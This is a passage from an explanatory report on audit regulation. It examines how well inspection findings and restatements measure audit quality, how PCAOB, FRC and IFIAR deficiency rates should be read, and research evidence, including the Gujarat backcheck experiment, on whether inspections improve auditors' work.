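Inspection findings and restatements do not move together. Teitelbaum reported that restatements fell from 858 in 2013 to 402 in 2022, but also described an overall rise in inspection findings. In a speech the PCAOB published in December 2024, Williams welcomed significant improvements in inspection results at the largest firms, but quoted a news report that the number of US companies withdrawing their accounts because of errors had reached a nine-year high. Timing may explain some of this. Doxey and colleagues found that a material misstatement typically went uncorrected for about a year and a half, so a given year's restatements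 mostly concern accounts that auditors approved earlier.

### How much misreporting stays hidden

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how much misconduct goes undetected. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed companies. After the Enron scandal, these companies had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Andersen's former clients also faced unusual suspicion from journalists, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) and their own directors.

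The method compares these companies with the clients of other auditors over the same months. Suppose that 100 companies in each of two equally large groups are misreporting. Intense scrutiny exposes all 100 in the Andersen group, while ordinary scrutiny exposes 33 in the other. Ordinary scrutiny then detects 33% of misreporting, so the true amount is about three times what people normally see.

The researchers studied 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other US companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted misconduct that had begun by the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The estimated detection rate was 0.29 for frauds that auditors helped to expose, 0.34 for restatements (excluding clerical errors), 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for cases that led to SEC accounting enforcement. Their best estimate, 0.33 (95% confidence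 interval 0.24 to 0.45), combines the auditor-exposed frauds and the restatements, the two types that new auditors were most likely to catch.

They then divided the observed rate of misconduct by this detection rate. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that was later discovered, so the estimated true share is 10%, with a confidence interval from 7% to 14%. For restatements, the same calculation raises the share from 13.5% to 41%.

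The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies before the scandal. The researchers checked eight indicators for 1998 to 2000 and found no significant sign of greater dishonesty. Andersen's clients did have more restatements over those three years, 16.4% against 13.7%, but a gap of that size could not explain a threefold difference in discovery. The calculation also assumes that the scrutiny of former Andersen clients exposed all their misconduct. It almost certainly did not, and any misconduct that stayed hidden would make the true total higher than the estimate.

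Several checks supported the results. When the researchers compared the same two groups in 2004 to 2006, after the scrutiny had faded, they found no significant difference. When they left out industries one at a time, the detection rate for restatements stayed between 0.31 and 0.37, but the rate for auditor-exposed fraud doubled to 0.59 without communications and transport companies. That jump is not very surprising because the whole sample contained only 21 such frauds. Some of the extra restatements, however, may have occurred because a new auditor read an ambiguous accounting rule differently from the old one and insisted on a correction.

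The 10% and the 41% are not rates of failed audits, although people sometimes quote them that way. The frauds are allegations that companies settled out of court, and some had little to do with accounting. Shareholders of the auction house Sotheby's, for example, sued because it had not told them that its revenue depended on price fixing. The 41% includes many errors that may have been minor, and Dyck and colleagues say they do not want to conclude that 41% of large companies commit severe misreporting each year, although their conclusion describes the misreporting as material. The estimate for auditor-exposed fraud, about 2.5% of large companies a year, is probably the closest to a rate of serious audit failure. It is not far from the average restatement rate that Doxey and colleagues found, although the 2.5% leaves out honest mistakes.

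The two papers differ much more on cost. Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud destroys 1.6% of the value of listed companies each year, more than sixty times the loss that Doxey and colleagues attribute to restatements. Doxey and colleagues count only the fall in share prices when a company announces a restatement. Dyck and colleagues include undetected frauds, assuming that each costs a company about 11% of its value, and they use 25% for detected frauds.

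All of this evidence on detection comes from before the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms could have had much effect, and Dyck and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the reforms reduced the problem. More recent estimates are very uncertain. Doxey and colleagues describe a 2025 survey by Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg in which no executive admitted to financial statement fraud when asked directly. The survey also asked indirectly, by mixing the question into a list of harmless statements so that nobody had to confess to a particular one. The estimate from this method was that 12.4% of companies had committed such fraud in the past five years, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.2% to 23.6%. Doxey and colleagues doubt that hidden misstatements are so common, because short sellers, whistleblowers, lawyers and new managers all have reasons to expose them.

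### Whether deficient audits go with worse accounts

If inspectors were only finding fault with paperwork, the accounts behind deficient audits should be no worse than other accounts. Outsiders cannot easily test this because the PCAOB does not name the companies. Aobdia was able to test it in *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* (2019) with access to two confidential datasets, one of the PCAOB's findings on individual audits and the other of the results of audit firms' own internal inspections.

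Audit researchers rarely see audit files, so they rely on indirect measures of quality. Aobdia compared fifteen of these measures with the two sets of inspection results. Three had a statistically significant association with both sets: whether the company restated its accounts, whether it narrowly avoided reporting a loss, and how much it paid for the audit. Seven were associated with only one set, and five with neither.

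Restatements are the important measure for this dispute because they show that accounts were wrong, whereas inspectors check whether the auditor had enough evidence. Restatements are associated with the PCAOB's findings and also with those of the firms' internal inspections, and firms have little reason to invent criticisms of their own partners. It is therefore hard to dismiss the PCAOB's findings as pedantry. The five measures that matched neither set of findings are more of a problem for academics, some of whom may have been studying something that practising auditors would not recognise as audit quality.

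*The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, an earlier working paper by Aobdia, used only the PCAOB data and fewer measures, but it shows how large the differences are. It covers 3,997 inspected audits of accounts for 2003 to 2012, and 27% of those audits had a finding. Companies later restated 15% of the accounts whose audits had a finding and 10% of the others. After adjusting for company size, complexity and other factors, Aobdia found that audits of accounts that were later restated were 11 percentage points more likely to have a finding. The difference was 7 points for companies that had narrowly avoided a loss, which are suspect because a manager facing a small loss has a strong motive to inflate the figures to show a small profit.

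The 15% is much higher than the industry's one in 39. The industry counted only major restatements that resulted from an inspection, while Aobdia counted every restatement due to accounting errors or fraud, whether or not an inspection led to it. The industry's figure therefore doesn't show that the other 38 sets of accounts were never corrected, though many people who cite it probably think it does.

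Auditors add a "going concern" warning to their opinion when they seriously doubt that a company will survive the next year. Such warnings appeared in 9% of the deficient audits and 5% of the others. Researchers had expected the opposite. Companies dislike these warnings, so researchers had often treated them as a sign of a good, independent auditor. Aobdia suggests that some auditors use the warning as a disclaimer and then do less work, because it reduces their risk in a lawsuit. Failing companies may also keep poor records, which would make them harder to audit.

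Public data were a weak guide to inspectors' findings. All the useful measures together explained only 6% to 15% of the variation in who received a finding. Aobdia thinks this is partly because most of the measures detect a bad audit only when the company's draft accounts were also bad. Auditor A would look fine on nearly all of them. The data also record only whether an audit had a finding, so they don't show which audits nearly failed.

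The working paper's figures show roughly how much a finding should change an investor's estimate of the chance that a company will later restate its accounts. Before learning the result of an inspection, she would put that chance at about 11%. A finding would raise it to 15%, and a clean result would lower it to 10%. Because clean results are much more common than findings, nearly two-thirds of the accounts that companies later restated came from audits that had passed inspection. Even these modest differences may overstate how well findings predict errors, since an inspection sometimes causes the restatement by prompting the auditor to recheck the accounts.

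### What each side must assume

Judging audits by the accuracy of the accounts requires assuming that most material misstatements are discovered. Doxey and colleagues acknowledge that some are not, but say that even doubling their restatement rate would leave most years below 5%. Their restatement rate averages 3.1%, so the true average is below 5% if at least 62% of material misstatements are discovered. If only one-third are, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for an earlier period and a broader class of errors, the true average is above 9%. The argument is safer for recent years, when restatement rates of 1% to 2% would require a detection rate of only 20% to 40%, although there has been less time to discover errors in the latest accounts.

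They must also assume that the accounts are accurate partly because of the auditors. If companies' drafts are nearly always right, auditor A would have an excellent record too. The drafts may be right partly because managers expect someone to test them. Auditors like A could then keep good records for several years, until managers realised that nobody was checking. A regulator who watched only restatements would learn of the problem late.

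Anyone who relies on inspection findings assumes that the auditing standards require the right work. Inspectors can find an audit deficient because the auditor skipped a required test, even if that test would hardly ever have exposed an error. Aobdia's results suggest that findings are somewhat related to the state of the accounts, but they do not show that every required test is worth its cost. A simple count of deficient audits also treats an auditor who did not test revenue the same as one whose sample was somewhat too small.

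Independent auditors could test this more directly by taking a random sample of deficient audits and a random sample of clean ones, carrying out the missing work using the companies' own books, and comparing how often they found a material error. This would be expensive and need the companies' cooperation, but it would not depend on errors happening to come to light.

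## What yearly deficiency rates show

Regulators, newspapers and audit firms usually sum up a year of inspections with the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits with at least one serious finding. When EY's rate fell to 5% in 2025, the firm called it the best in its history and credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, as Ho and Flook reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

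The table gives the main series. The PCAOB's figures count audits with a Part I.A deficiency, and each year's inspections mostly cover audits of the previous year's accounts. The early figures come from *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025) and the latest from *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026), which summarises a staff report of October 2026. IFIAR's survey counts listed-company audits by the six largest international networks in which a regulator found a significant breach of auditing standards. The FRC publishes the share of audits that earn its top two grades, so the table shows the remaining share, listed under the year the inspection cycle began.

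| Year | PCAOB, Big Four | PCAOB, all firms | IFIAR, six networks | FRC, six largest firms | FRC, all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | – | 47% | – | – |
| 2020 | 12% | 29% | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% | 30% | 26% | – |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% | 26% | 24% | – |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% | 32% | 26% | – |
| 2024 | 20% | 39% (later 38%) | 34% | 14% | 21% |
| 2025 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 17% | 21% |

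The Big Four's American deficiency rate drifted down through the 2010s and began to climb after 2020, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won't Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* (2026). The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) links the climb to the pandemic. It credits the 2024 fall to changes at the firms, such as more time working together on site, more training for junior staff and closer supervision. The cause of the much larger fall in 2025 is disputed, and CLS Blue Sky Blog and others suspect that it may reflect changes in the inspectors more than in the auditors.

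IFIAR's rate has risen since 2022, but its 2025 survey cannot reflect the latest fall in the American rate. The survey generally covers reports that regulators issued in the year to June 2025, and the PCAOB did not publish its 2025 results for the largest firms until August 2026.

British results are easy to misquote because the FRC publishes one figure for the six largest firms and another for all firms. At the six largest, the share of audits earning one of the top two grades fell from 86% in the results published in 2025 to 83% in the 2026 results. Across all firms, it was 79% in both years. Comparing the 2025 figure for the six largest firms with the 2026 figure for all firms would wrongly suggest a seven-point fall.

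### Whose audits are in the average

The PCAOB's 23% deficiency rate for 2025 comes from 780 audits at 143 firms, which range from Deloitte to firms with a single listed client. The Big Four had about 20 deficient audits out of 256. BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms, had 19 out of 56. Outside the Big Four, roughly 30% of the inspected audits were deficient.

The Big Four audit about 80% of the US market by value but account for only a third of the inspected audits, so the average gives small firms much more weight than their market share warrants. Weighting the two groups by market value would lower the 2025 rate from 23% to about 12%. That figure is still rough, because inspectors do not choose a representative sample from either group. Neither rate is much use to someone who owns shares in one small company with a little-known auditor.

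Rates for the smaller firms are higher and vary more. Jha reports that among US firms outside the six networks, those with 100 or fewer listed clients had deficiencies in 32% of inspected audits in 2025, down from 53% in 2024. The rate at the larger firms in this group fell from 52% to 18%. (The PCAOB inspected eight of these larger firms in 2024 as part of its yearly programme, although CLS Blue Sky Blog counts only the six network firms as annually inspected.) Among foreign firms, the rate rose from 24% to 26% at members of the six networks and fell from 76% to 58% at the others.

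Even an average for one group of firms can mislead. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities* (2024) reports that some of the larger US firms outside the networks had deficiency rates near 10%, while others had rates between 80% and 100%. The group's average was about 50%, but hardly any firm had a rate close to that. In 2024, B F Borgers was no longer in the group and another firm had joined, so the averages for the two years cover partly different firms.

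The PCAOB inspects audits of brokerages under a separate programme, which covered 103 audits at 61 firms in 2025, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found 66% of the brokerage audits they selected that year failed to meet US standards, down from more than 75% in 2024. That may be a lower threshold for a deficiency than Part I.A uses, in which case the 66% is not comparable with the 23% for listed companies.

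Some very high rates came from firms that the PCAOB was inspecting for the first time. The PCAOB gained full access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong only in 2022, after Congress passed a law that threatened to bar their clients from American exchanges. Inspectors reviewed four audits at each of two firms and found Part I.A deficiencies in all four at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong (PCAOB, 2023). Erica Williams, then the board's chair, called the rates unacceptable but consistent with first inspections in other countries.

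Eight audits are too few for a precise rate. A firm that does half its audits badly would fail on every audit in a sample of four about one time in sixteen. The inspectors also deliberately included large state-owned companies and sensitive industries, whose audits the Chinese authorities had previously withheld. Still, both firms belong to Big Four networks, and the American members of those networks had a combined deficiency rate of 26% that year, so a familiar name on the audit opinion did not reliably indicate the same standard of work. Firms new to inspection may do worse audits, or they may not yet know how much inspectors expect them to record.

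### Quality, selection and threshold

A deficiency rate depends on how good the audits are, which ones the inspectors review, and how serious a fault must be before it counts.

Suppose that auditors in some country carry out 1,000 audits a year. Of the 100 risky ones, 40% are deficient, and of the 900 ordinary ones, 10% are. That makes 40 plus 90 deficient audits, so the true rate is 13%. The inspectors open 40 risky audits and 10 ordinary ones. They can expect to find 16 deficient audits among the risky ones and one among the ordinary ones, which is 17 out of 50, or 34%. The general formula is:

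*observed rate = (risky share of inspections × risky audits' deficiency rate) + (ordinary share of inspections × ordinary audits' deficiency rate)*

Suppose 40% of risky audits and 10% of ordinary ones are deficient. If 80% of inspections are of risky audits, the observed deficiency rate is 34% (80% × 40% + 20% × 10%). If inspectors chose 10 risky audits and 40 ordinary ones the next year, they would expect to find eight deficient audits, a rate of 16%. The rate would fall by more than half even though no auditor had done anything differently.

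A real improvement can also barely change the reported rate. If auditors halved the deficiency rate in ordinary audits, from 10% to 5%, the country would have 45 fewer deficient audits and the true rate would fall from 13% to 8.5%. But if inspectors still opened 40 risky audits and 10 ordinary ones, the rate they found would fall only from 34% to 33%. Risk-based selection is a sensible way to find bad audits, but it overrepresents risky ones, so the resulting rate is a poor measure of how common bad audits are.

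In 2024, PCAOB inspectors found a Part I.A deficiency in 37% of the audits they chose for risk and 19% of those they chose at random. In 2023, the rates were 40% and 39%. The FRC's sample of lower-risk audits also showed no significant difference in quality. The fourfold gap in the example is therefore wider than any these regulators have reported, and in some years selection may barely distort the rate.

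One plausible reason is that audit firms can also tell which clients are risky and assign their best people to them. Inspectors judge risk mainly by the company's accounts, and a company with difficult accounts may still have a careful auditor. Some randomly picked audits will also be risky, which narrows the gap.

In the American figures, both the risk-based and the random rates are below the average for all firms, which was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. This is presumably because the two rates leave out many audits by small firms, where deficiencies are most common and inspectors may have only one or two audits to choose from. The random rate probably comes closest to measuring ordinary audit quality at the larger firms, but it is based on few audits. At annually inspected firms, random picks made up only 16% to 21% of selections from 2022 to 2024.

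The threshold for counting a deficiency matters at least as much. In 2024, 76% of the randomly chosen audits had a deficiency in Part I.A, I.B or I.C. The rate drops to 19% when only a lack of evidence for the opinion counts, which excludes problems such as a missing communication with the audit committee.

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of randomly selected audits with any deficiency rose from 67% to 76%, while the share with a Part I.A deficiency fell from 39% to 19%. Auditors' mistakes may have become more frequent but less serious. In 2024, inspectors also carried out certain procedures on every audit they inspected, which would tend to turn up more small lapses. Inspectors may also have become more willing to classify borderline faults as minor. Outsiders cannot tell from the totals which of these explanations are right. They would need to see how inspectors classified similar faults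 in both years.

The contrast is sharper in Britain, where in 2025/26 the FRC gave one of its top two grades to only 46% of the audits it inspected at firms outside the largest six. The accountants' professional bodies, which inspect these firms' audits of private companies, charities and other less prominent clients, rated 92% good or generally acceptable. The FRC thinks the gap may partly reflect the size and complexity of the audits. The professional bodies may also be more lenient. Both sets of inspectors would have to grade the same files to show how much each explanation contributes.

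### Where findings recur

Inspectors in different countries find fault with the same parts of the audit year after year, including accounting estimates, revenue, internal controls and impairment (the write-down a company must record when an asset is worth less than its books show).

The ranking of problem areas depends on whether one counts findings or the share of audits with at least one. IFIAR's 2025 survey contains more findings about internal controls (213) than about estimates (166) or revenue (72). But inspectors do not examine every area equally often, and one audit can have several findings in the same area. Estimates had the highest rate, with at least one finding in 22% of the audits where inspectors examined them, compared with 14% for internal controls and 8% for revenue.

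Revenue therefore ranks near the top partly because inspectors examine it so often. According to Ho and Flook's figures, inspectors examined it in 185 of the Big Four's 256 audits in 2025 and found only about eight deficiencies. They also found eight at BDO and Grant Thornton, but in 42 audits. Large firms may have become quite good at auditing revenue because they have known for years that inspectors would probably look at it.

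The high rate of findings on impairment cannot be explained by how often inspectors check it. Among inspections that covered impairment, the FRC had findings in 49% in 2025/26 and 47% the year before, about twice the rate for revenue. These percentages include lesser findings, so an audit can have one and still earn a good grade. Suppose a company paid $500 million for a rival and must now decide whether the business is still worth that much. The answer depends on forecasts of the business's sales and costs for years ahead, and the managers who made the purchase have a reason to be hopeful. The FRC's findings on impairment most often concern auditors who did not properly evaluate or challenge the assumptions behind such forecasts.

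PCAOB staff suggest that auditors may anchor on management's estimate. An auditor who starts from the company's figure of 6% annual growth may look for reasons to accept it and give too little weight to evidence for 2%. IFIAR's survey fits this explanation. Among the findings on estimates that regulators described in more detail, 95 were for failing to assess whether assumptions were reasonable, and 31 were for failing to test the accuracy of the data.

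Many findings describe clear failures that involve little fine judgement. PCAOB staff give the example of auditors who used software to check revenue against other data, noticed that some of the data had nothing to do with revenue, and did not consider what that meant for the test. Other auditors tested a company's controls partway through the year and then did not check, even by asking, whether the controls still worked at year-end. Some findings on estimates are probably more debatable, because estimates have no right answer and an inspector who reads a file a year later can nearly always think of another question that the auditor might have asked.

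The difficulty of the work doesn't fully explain the deficiencies either. PCAOB inspectors also look at simpler, more routine areas that they have not often reviewed, and in 2022 to 2024 they found deficiencies there 10% to 15% of the time, mostly in accruals, debt, equity and expenses. Auditors evidently make serious mistakes in routine work too, perhaps because they expect nobody to check it.

Audit firms investigate their own deficient audits, and the FRC has collected the causes they report. These include poor planning, late information from clients, too much reliance on last year's work, and senior staff who became involved too late to challenge anything. The causes are plausible, and reliance on last year's work would help explain why the same faults return. But firms can establish that a habit causes deficiencies only if they also look for it in audits that passed. If half of all audit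 teams rely too much on last year's file, investigators will find that habit in many deficient audits even if it does no harm.

### Comparing years and countries

Small samples limit what a single year's change can show. One more or one fewer deficient audit changes a Big Four firm's American rate by about 1.6 percentage points, and BDO's by more than three. Deloitte's rate was 5% in 2025 (three deficient audits out of 64) and 4% in 2020 (two out of 53), so the two years were practically the same. The FRC's 46% for smaller British firms appears to represent six successes out of 13 audits. One more would have raised it to 54%, as large a change as the reported improvement from 38%.

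Deficiency rates can change because regulators look for different things, even if auditors work as they did before. In IFIAR's survey, the share of audits with a finding about communication with the audit committee rose from 4% in 2024 (24 audits) to 11% in 2025 (79 audits). It had been between 4% and 5% in each of the three years before. Auditors in many countries are unlikely to have stopped talking to audit committees all at once, and some regulators may have begun to check this more closely. The number of audits with any finding rose by 35 that year. Findings about communication could account for the whole increase, or for none of it if the same audits also had other findings.

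IFIAR says no change in reporting has significantly influenced its results so far, but warns that the deficiency rate can move for reasons unrelated to audit quality because most of its members do not inspect every network firm each year. Changes in membership are a weaker explanation for the recent rise, because 30 regulators that reported in all three years from 2023 to 2025 supplied 92% of the audits in the latest survey. IFIAR prefers a three-year average, which rose from 30% to 33%, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026). The networks are therefore moving away from their agreed target, a fall from 32% in 2023 to 24% by 2027.

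Long trends in one regulator's figures are more believable than yearly changes, if its methods stay much the same. Lasting differences between groups of firms are more believable still, because the same inspectors judge both groups in the same year. In each of the five British cycles from 2021/22 to 2025/26, the largest six firms had at least 74% of their inspected audits in the top two grades, while the other firms had at most 46%. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap in all five cycles. Smaller firms' clients may keep poorer records, which would make the audits harder, but investors in those clients still have a less well-supported audit opinion to rely on.

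Comparisons between countries are much weaker. The published rates cannot establish the FRC's (2025) claim that British audit quality "compares favourably internationally", because the FRC's grades and the PCAOB's Part I.A deficiencies measure different things. In 2024, 59% of the audits the PCAOB inspected also required an opinion on the company's internal controls, so an American audit can be deficient because of work that British auditors generally do not have to do. A country whose regulator inspects only the most worrying audits and applies a strict standard could easily report a higher deficiency rate than a country with worse auditors.

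American deficiency rates may soon become harder to compare even from one year to the next. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, proposed that inspectors use each firm's own assessment of which clients and accounts are risky. He also said the board might inspect more audits. If better information leads inspectors to worse audits, the deficiency rate will rise even if audit quality has not changed. The board could keep one series comparable by selecting a larger random sample of audits each year, judging them by a fixed standard and publishing their rate separately.

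## Whether inspection improves audits

Inspection can help in three ways. Inspectors may catch a bad audit in time for the auditor to fix it (detection). Auditors may take more care because inspectors might review their files or have just criticised one of those files (deterrence, defined broadly to include learning from mistakes). Investors may have more reason to trust a company's accounts when an independent body inspects its auditor (certification).

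Deterrence, certification and detection can each happen without the others. Auditors could improve without investors noticing, and inspections that changed nothing could still reassure people. Deterrence has the best support, because researchers using quite different data and comparison groups have found auditors working harder or reporting more problems. The evidence for certification is also fairly good, but it shows what investors believe rather than what auditors do. Inspectors clearly do detect problems, but they review too few audits for detection to achieve much alone.

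The effect of inspections on audit quality is hard to measure in the United States because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced them together with new rules on internal controls, audit committees and executives' certification of the accounts, all just after the Enron scandal. Any of these could explain an improvement in audits after 2002. Researchers have therefore studied auditors that inspectors reviewed late or could not inspect, and firms that inspectors criticised more heavily than others.

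### Catching bad audits

PCAOB inspectors soon found problems that peer reviewers had rarely reported. They criticised the quality controls of all the Big Four in the limited inspections of 2003, according to Gipper and colleagues. At smaller firms, close to 20% of the first inspection reports described a client's breach of accounting rules that the auditor had let pass. Peer reviews had contained almost no such findings, as Abbott, Buslepp and colleagues note in *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* (2023), citing Gunny and Zhang. Audit work is unlikely to have got that much worse in a few years, so the new inspectors were probably stricter or looked harder.

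The direct benefit of inspections is still small, and few lead to a major restatement. Inspectors examined about 50 of roughly 1,000 audits a year at each of the largest firms, according to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018). If a quarter of a firm's audits were deficient and inspectors picked 50 at random, they would find 12 or 13 of the deficient audits and miss more than 230. Choosing risky audits might help them find more, but they would still miss most. Any large benefit therefore has to come from improvements in audits that aren't inspected.

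### What auditors do after an inspection

The most detailed evidence on auditors' behaviour comes from *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (2018) by Aobdia, whom the PCAOB hired as a research fellow. He used confidential data that identified the inspected audits from 2003 to 2013 and, for the eight largest firms, recorded the hours each audit team worked from 2008 to 2013.

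After a Part I finding, the firm spent 9% more hours on the same client's audit the next year, compared with audits that inspectors had not reviewed. Partners' hours rose by 20%. Kellogg Insight reports that the client had fewer restatements two years later. Quality improved most where inspectors had also criticised the firm's quality control system, perhaps because fixing a firm-wide problem helped every team. The rise in partners' hours suggests that firms did more than tidy their working papers, since they would presumably have given that job to less expensive junior staff.

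The auditors also spent more hours on some uninspected audits if the same office or partner had received a finding on another audit. This matters more than fixing the inspected audit, since most of a firm's audits are not inspected.

After a clean result, by contrast, the quality of the client's next audit fell, and the auditors' hours dropped two years after the inspection. Aobdia suggests that teams relax, partly because an audit that has just passed is less likely to be inspected the following year. Some teams may also conclude that they have been doing more than they need to. Auditors who specialised in the client's industry did not cut back, which Aobdia attributes to clients hiring specialists in the expectation of better work. *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* describes auditors as moving, in several cases, towards the level needed to pass.

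Audit teams respond similarly to their firms' own internal inspections, whose timing they can often predict. They return to their earlier level of effort after a favourable rating and work harder after a bad one, according to *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*.

Because 72% of inspected audits passed, reduced effort after a pass could in principle outweigh increased effort after a finding. If hours rise by 9% on the 28% of audits with a finding, a 3.5% fall on the rest would cancel the gain among inspected audits. Aobdia still believes the net effect is positive, because the declines affected a limited number of audits. He suggests more random inspections, which would give a team that has just passed less reason to relax.

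Some of this pattern could appear even if auditors ignored the inspectors. An audit with a finding has often gone unusually badly, perhaps because the partner had too many clients that year, and the next one would probably go better anyway. Likewise, an audit that passes may have gone unusually well, so the next would tend to be a little worse. This explanation is less convincing for the extra hours on other audits by the same office or partner, although a bad year at one office could affect several audits at once.

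At the larger firms, a finding also made the client more likely to change auditors and the firm more likely to drop a difficult client. Dropping a client who withholds information protects the firm's record, but the client still needs an auditor and may look for one who asks fewer questions.

### Audits of internal controls

DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, examined whether whole firms change after criticism. They studied audits of internal controls, where auditors had probably become lax. When a company's controls have a material weakness, its auditor must issue an adverse opinion on them. Adverse opinions became rarer between 2005 and 2009, and the SEC suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses. The suspicion was plausible because Rice and Weber had found that only 32% of companies that later restated their accounts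 had disclosed a related weakness during the period of the error. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on these audits.

DeFond and Lennox calculated the share of each firm's inspected audits in which inspectors found fault with the work on controls. Firms that received more criticism went on to issue more adverse opinions. General pressure from the SEC should not produce this result, because the method compares each firm with itself over time and removes changes common to all firms in a given year.

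The effect was large in DeFond and Lennox's 2015 draft, which covers 2010 to 2013. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% at a firm with a deficiency rate at the 10th percentile and 5.2% at a firm with a rate at the 90th.

DeFond and Lennox found evidence that the additional adverse opinions reflected more thorough testing, rather than nervous auditors simply issuing more of them. The opinions went to companies whose accounts were misstated at the time, and a material misstatement implies that the controls had a material weakness. Audit firms that had issued more adverse opinions before an inspection did not get better results from it, so they had little to gain by issuing them mechanically. Audit fees also rose after criticism, which is consistent with auditors doing more work, though the increase was statistically significant only at the firms that the PCAOB inspects every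 year.

These results also weaken auditors' common complaint that inspectors mostly object to missing paperwork. If the auditors had done the tests and merely failed to record them, better records would not have led them to find more weaknesses.

### Auditors whom inspectors could not reach

Some foreign governments barred PCAOB inspectors from auditors with clients listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors in those countries with auditors in countries that allowed inspections. Auditors open to inspection issued more going concern warnings and reported more material weaknesses in controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups showed no observable difference before the inspection regime began.

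His comparison depends on whether inspectors could come, so it includes the effect of the threat of inspection as well as of actual inspections. The improvement appeared both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one, so local inspections are an unlikely explanation. Governments that kept inspectors out may still have differed from the others in ways that began to affect audits at about the same time.

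Lamoreaux counts more going concern warnings as a sign of better auditing, but Aobdia's earlier working paper found such warnings more often in audits that PCAOB inspectors considered deficient. Lamoreaux's other two measures, reported weaknesses and the lower level of earnings manipulation, are better evidence.

Inspections seem to improve audits more than the threat of inspection alone. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. These companies' audits improved after the auditor's first inspection, beyond any effect of the threat. The PCAOB has no responsibility for these companies, so a likely explanation is that the auditors applied what they had learned to other clients, or changed procedures for all their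 clients at once.

The frequency of inspection may also matter. *The unintended consequences of the frequency of PCAOB inspection* (2016) finds that, among small and midsize American firms, auditors at those inspected every year make more rigorous decisions than auditors at those inspected every three years. Firms on the annual schedule have more clients and may differ in other ways, but the result also held for firms that moved from the three-year schedule to the annual one.

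Most inspectors think auditors respond to inspections. In *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, a survey of 170 inspectors from 20 countries, 78% said that auditors frequently or very frequently adjusted their procedures because of inspections. When asked why, 80% of inspectors agreed that auditors wanted to keep criticism out of the inspection report, and 74% agreed that they wanted to reduce the risk of enforcement and fines. The researchers acknowledge that people who choose to work as inspectors probably overrate inspection, so they compared the answers with company accounts. A common statistical sign of unreliable earnings had fallen more in countries where inspectors reported stronger reactions from auditors.

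### Backchecks in Gujarat

Nobody has randomly assigned American auditors to inspection. The closest thing to such an experiment is a study of pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories there had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, whose staff visited three times a year to measure emissions. As in financial auditing, the factory chose and paid its auditor.

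Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Auditors often charged less for an audit than it cost to take the readings, which suggests that some never took them.

The sample contained 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

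- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per factory in the first year. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced backchecks of 20% of the readings, repeating the auditor's measurement at the same place, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per factory, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

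Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had colleges backcheck some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7% of these factories as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% were over it in the backchecks. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

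The reform cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked in both halves of the experiment at once reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement cannot be due only to better auditors joining the scheme. Nor can it be due only to higher income, since a firm could have used the extra money for its work in both halves.

The factories also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Capping a few extremely high readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

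It is unknown how much of this was due to the backchecks. Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package because the sample was too small to test each part separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable, and backchecks alone would give auditors only a weak incentive to be honest. Higher pay without backchecks would leave room for bribes.

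There is some evidence about individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so another change at the start of the year could have contributed. The bonus also needed the backchecks to measure accuracy.

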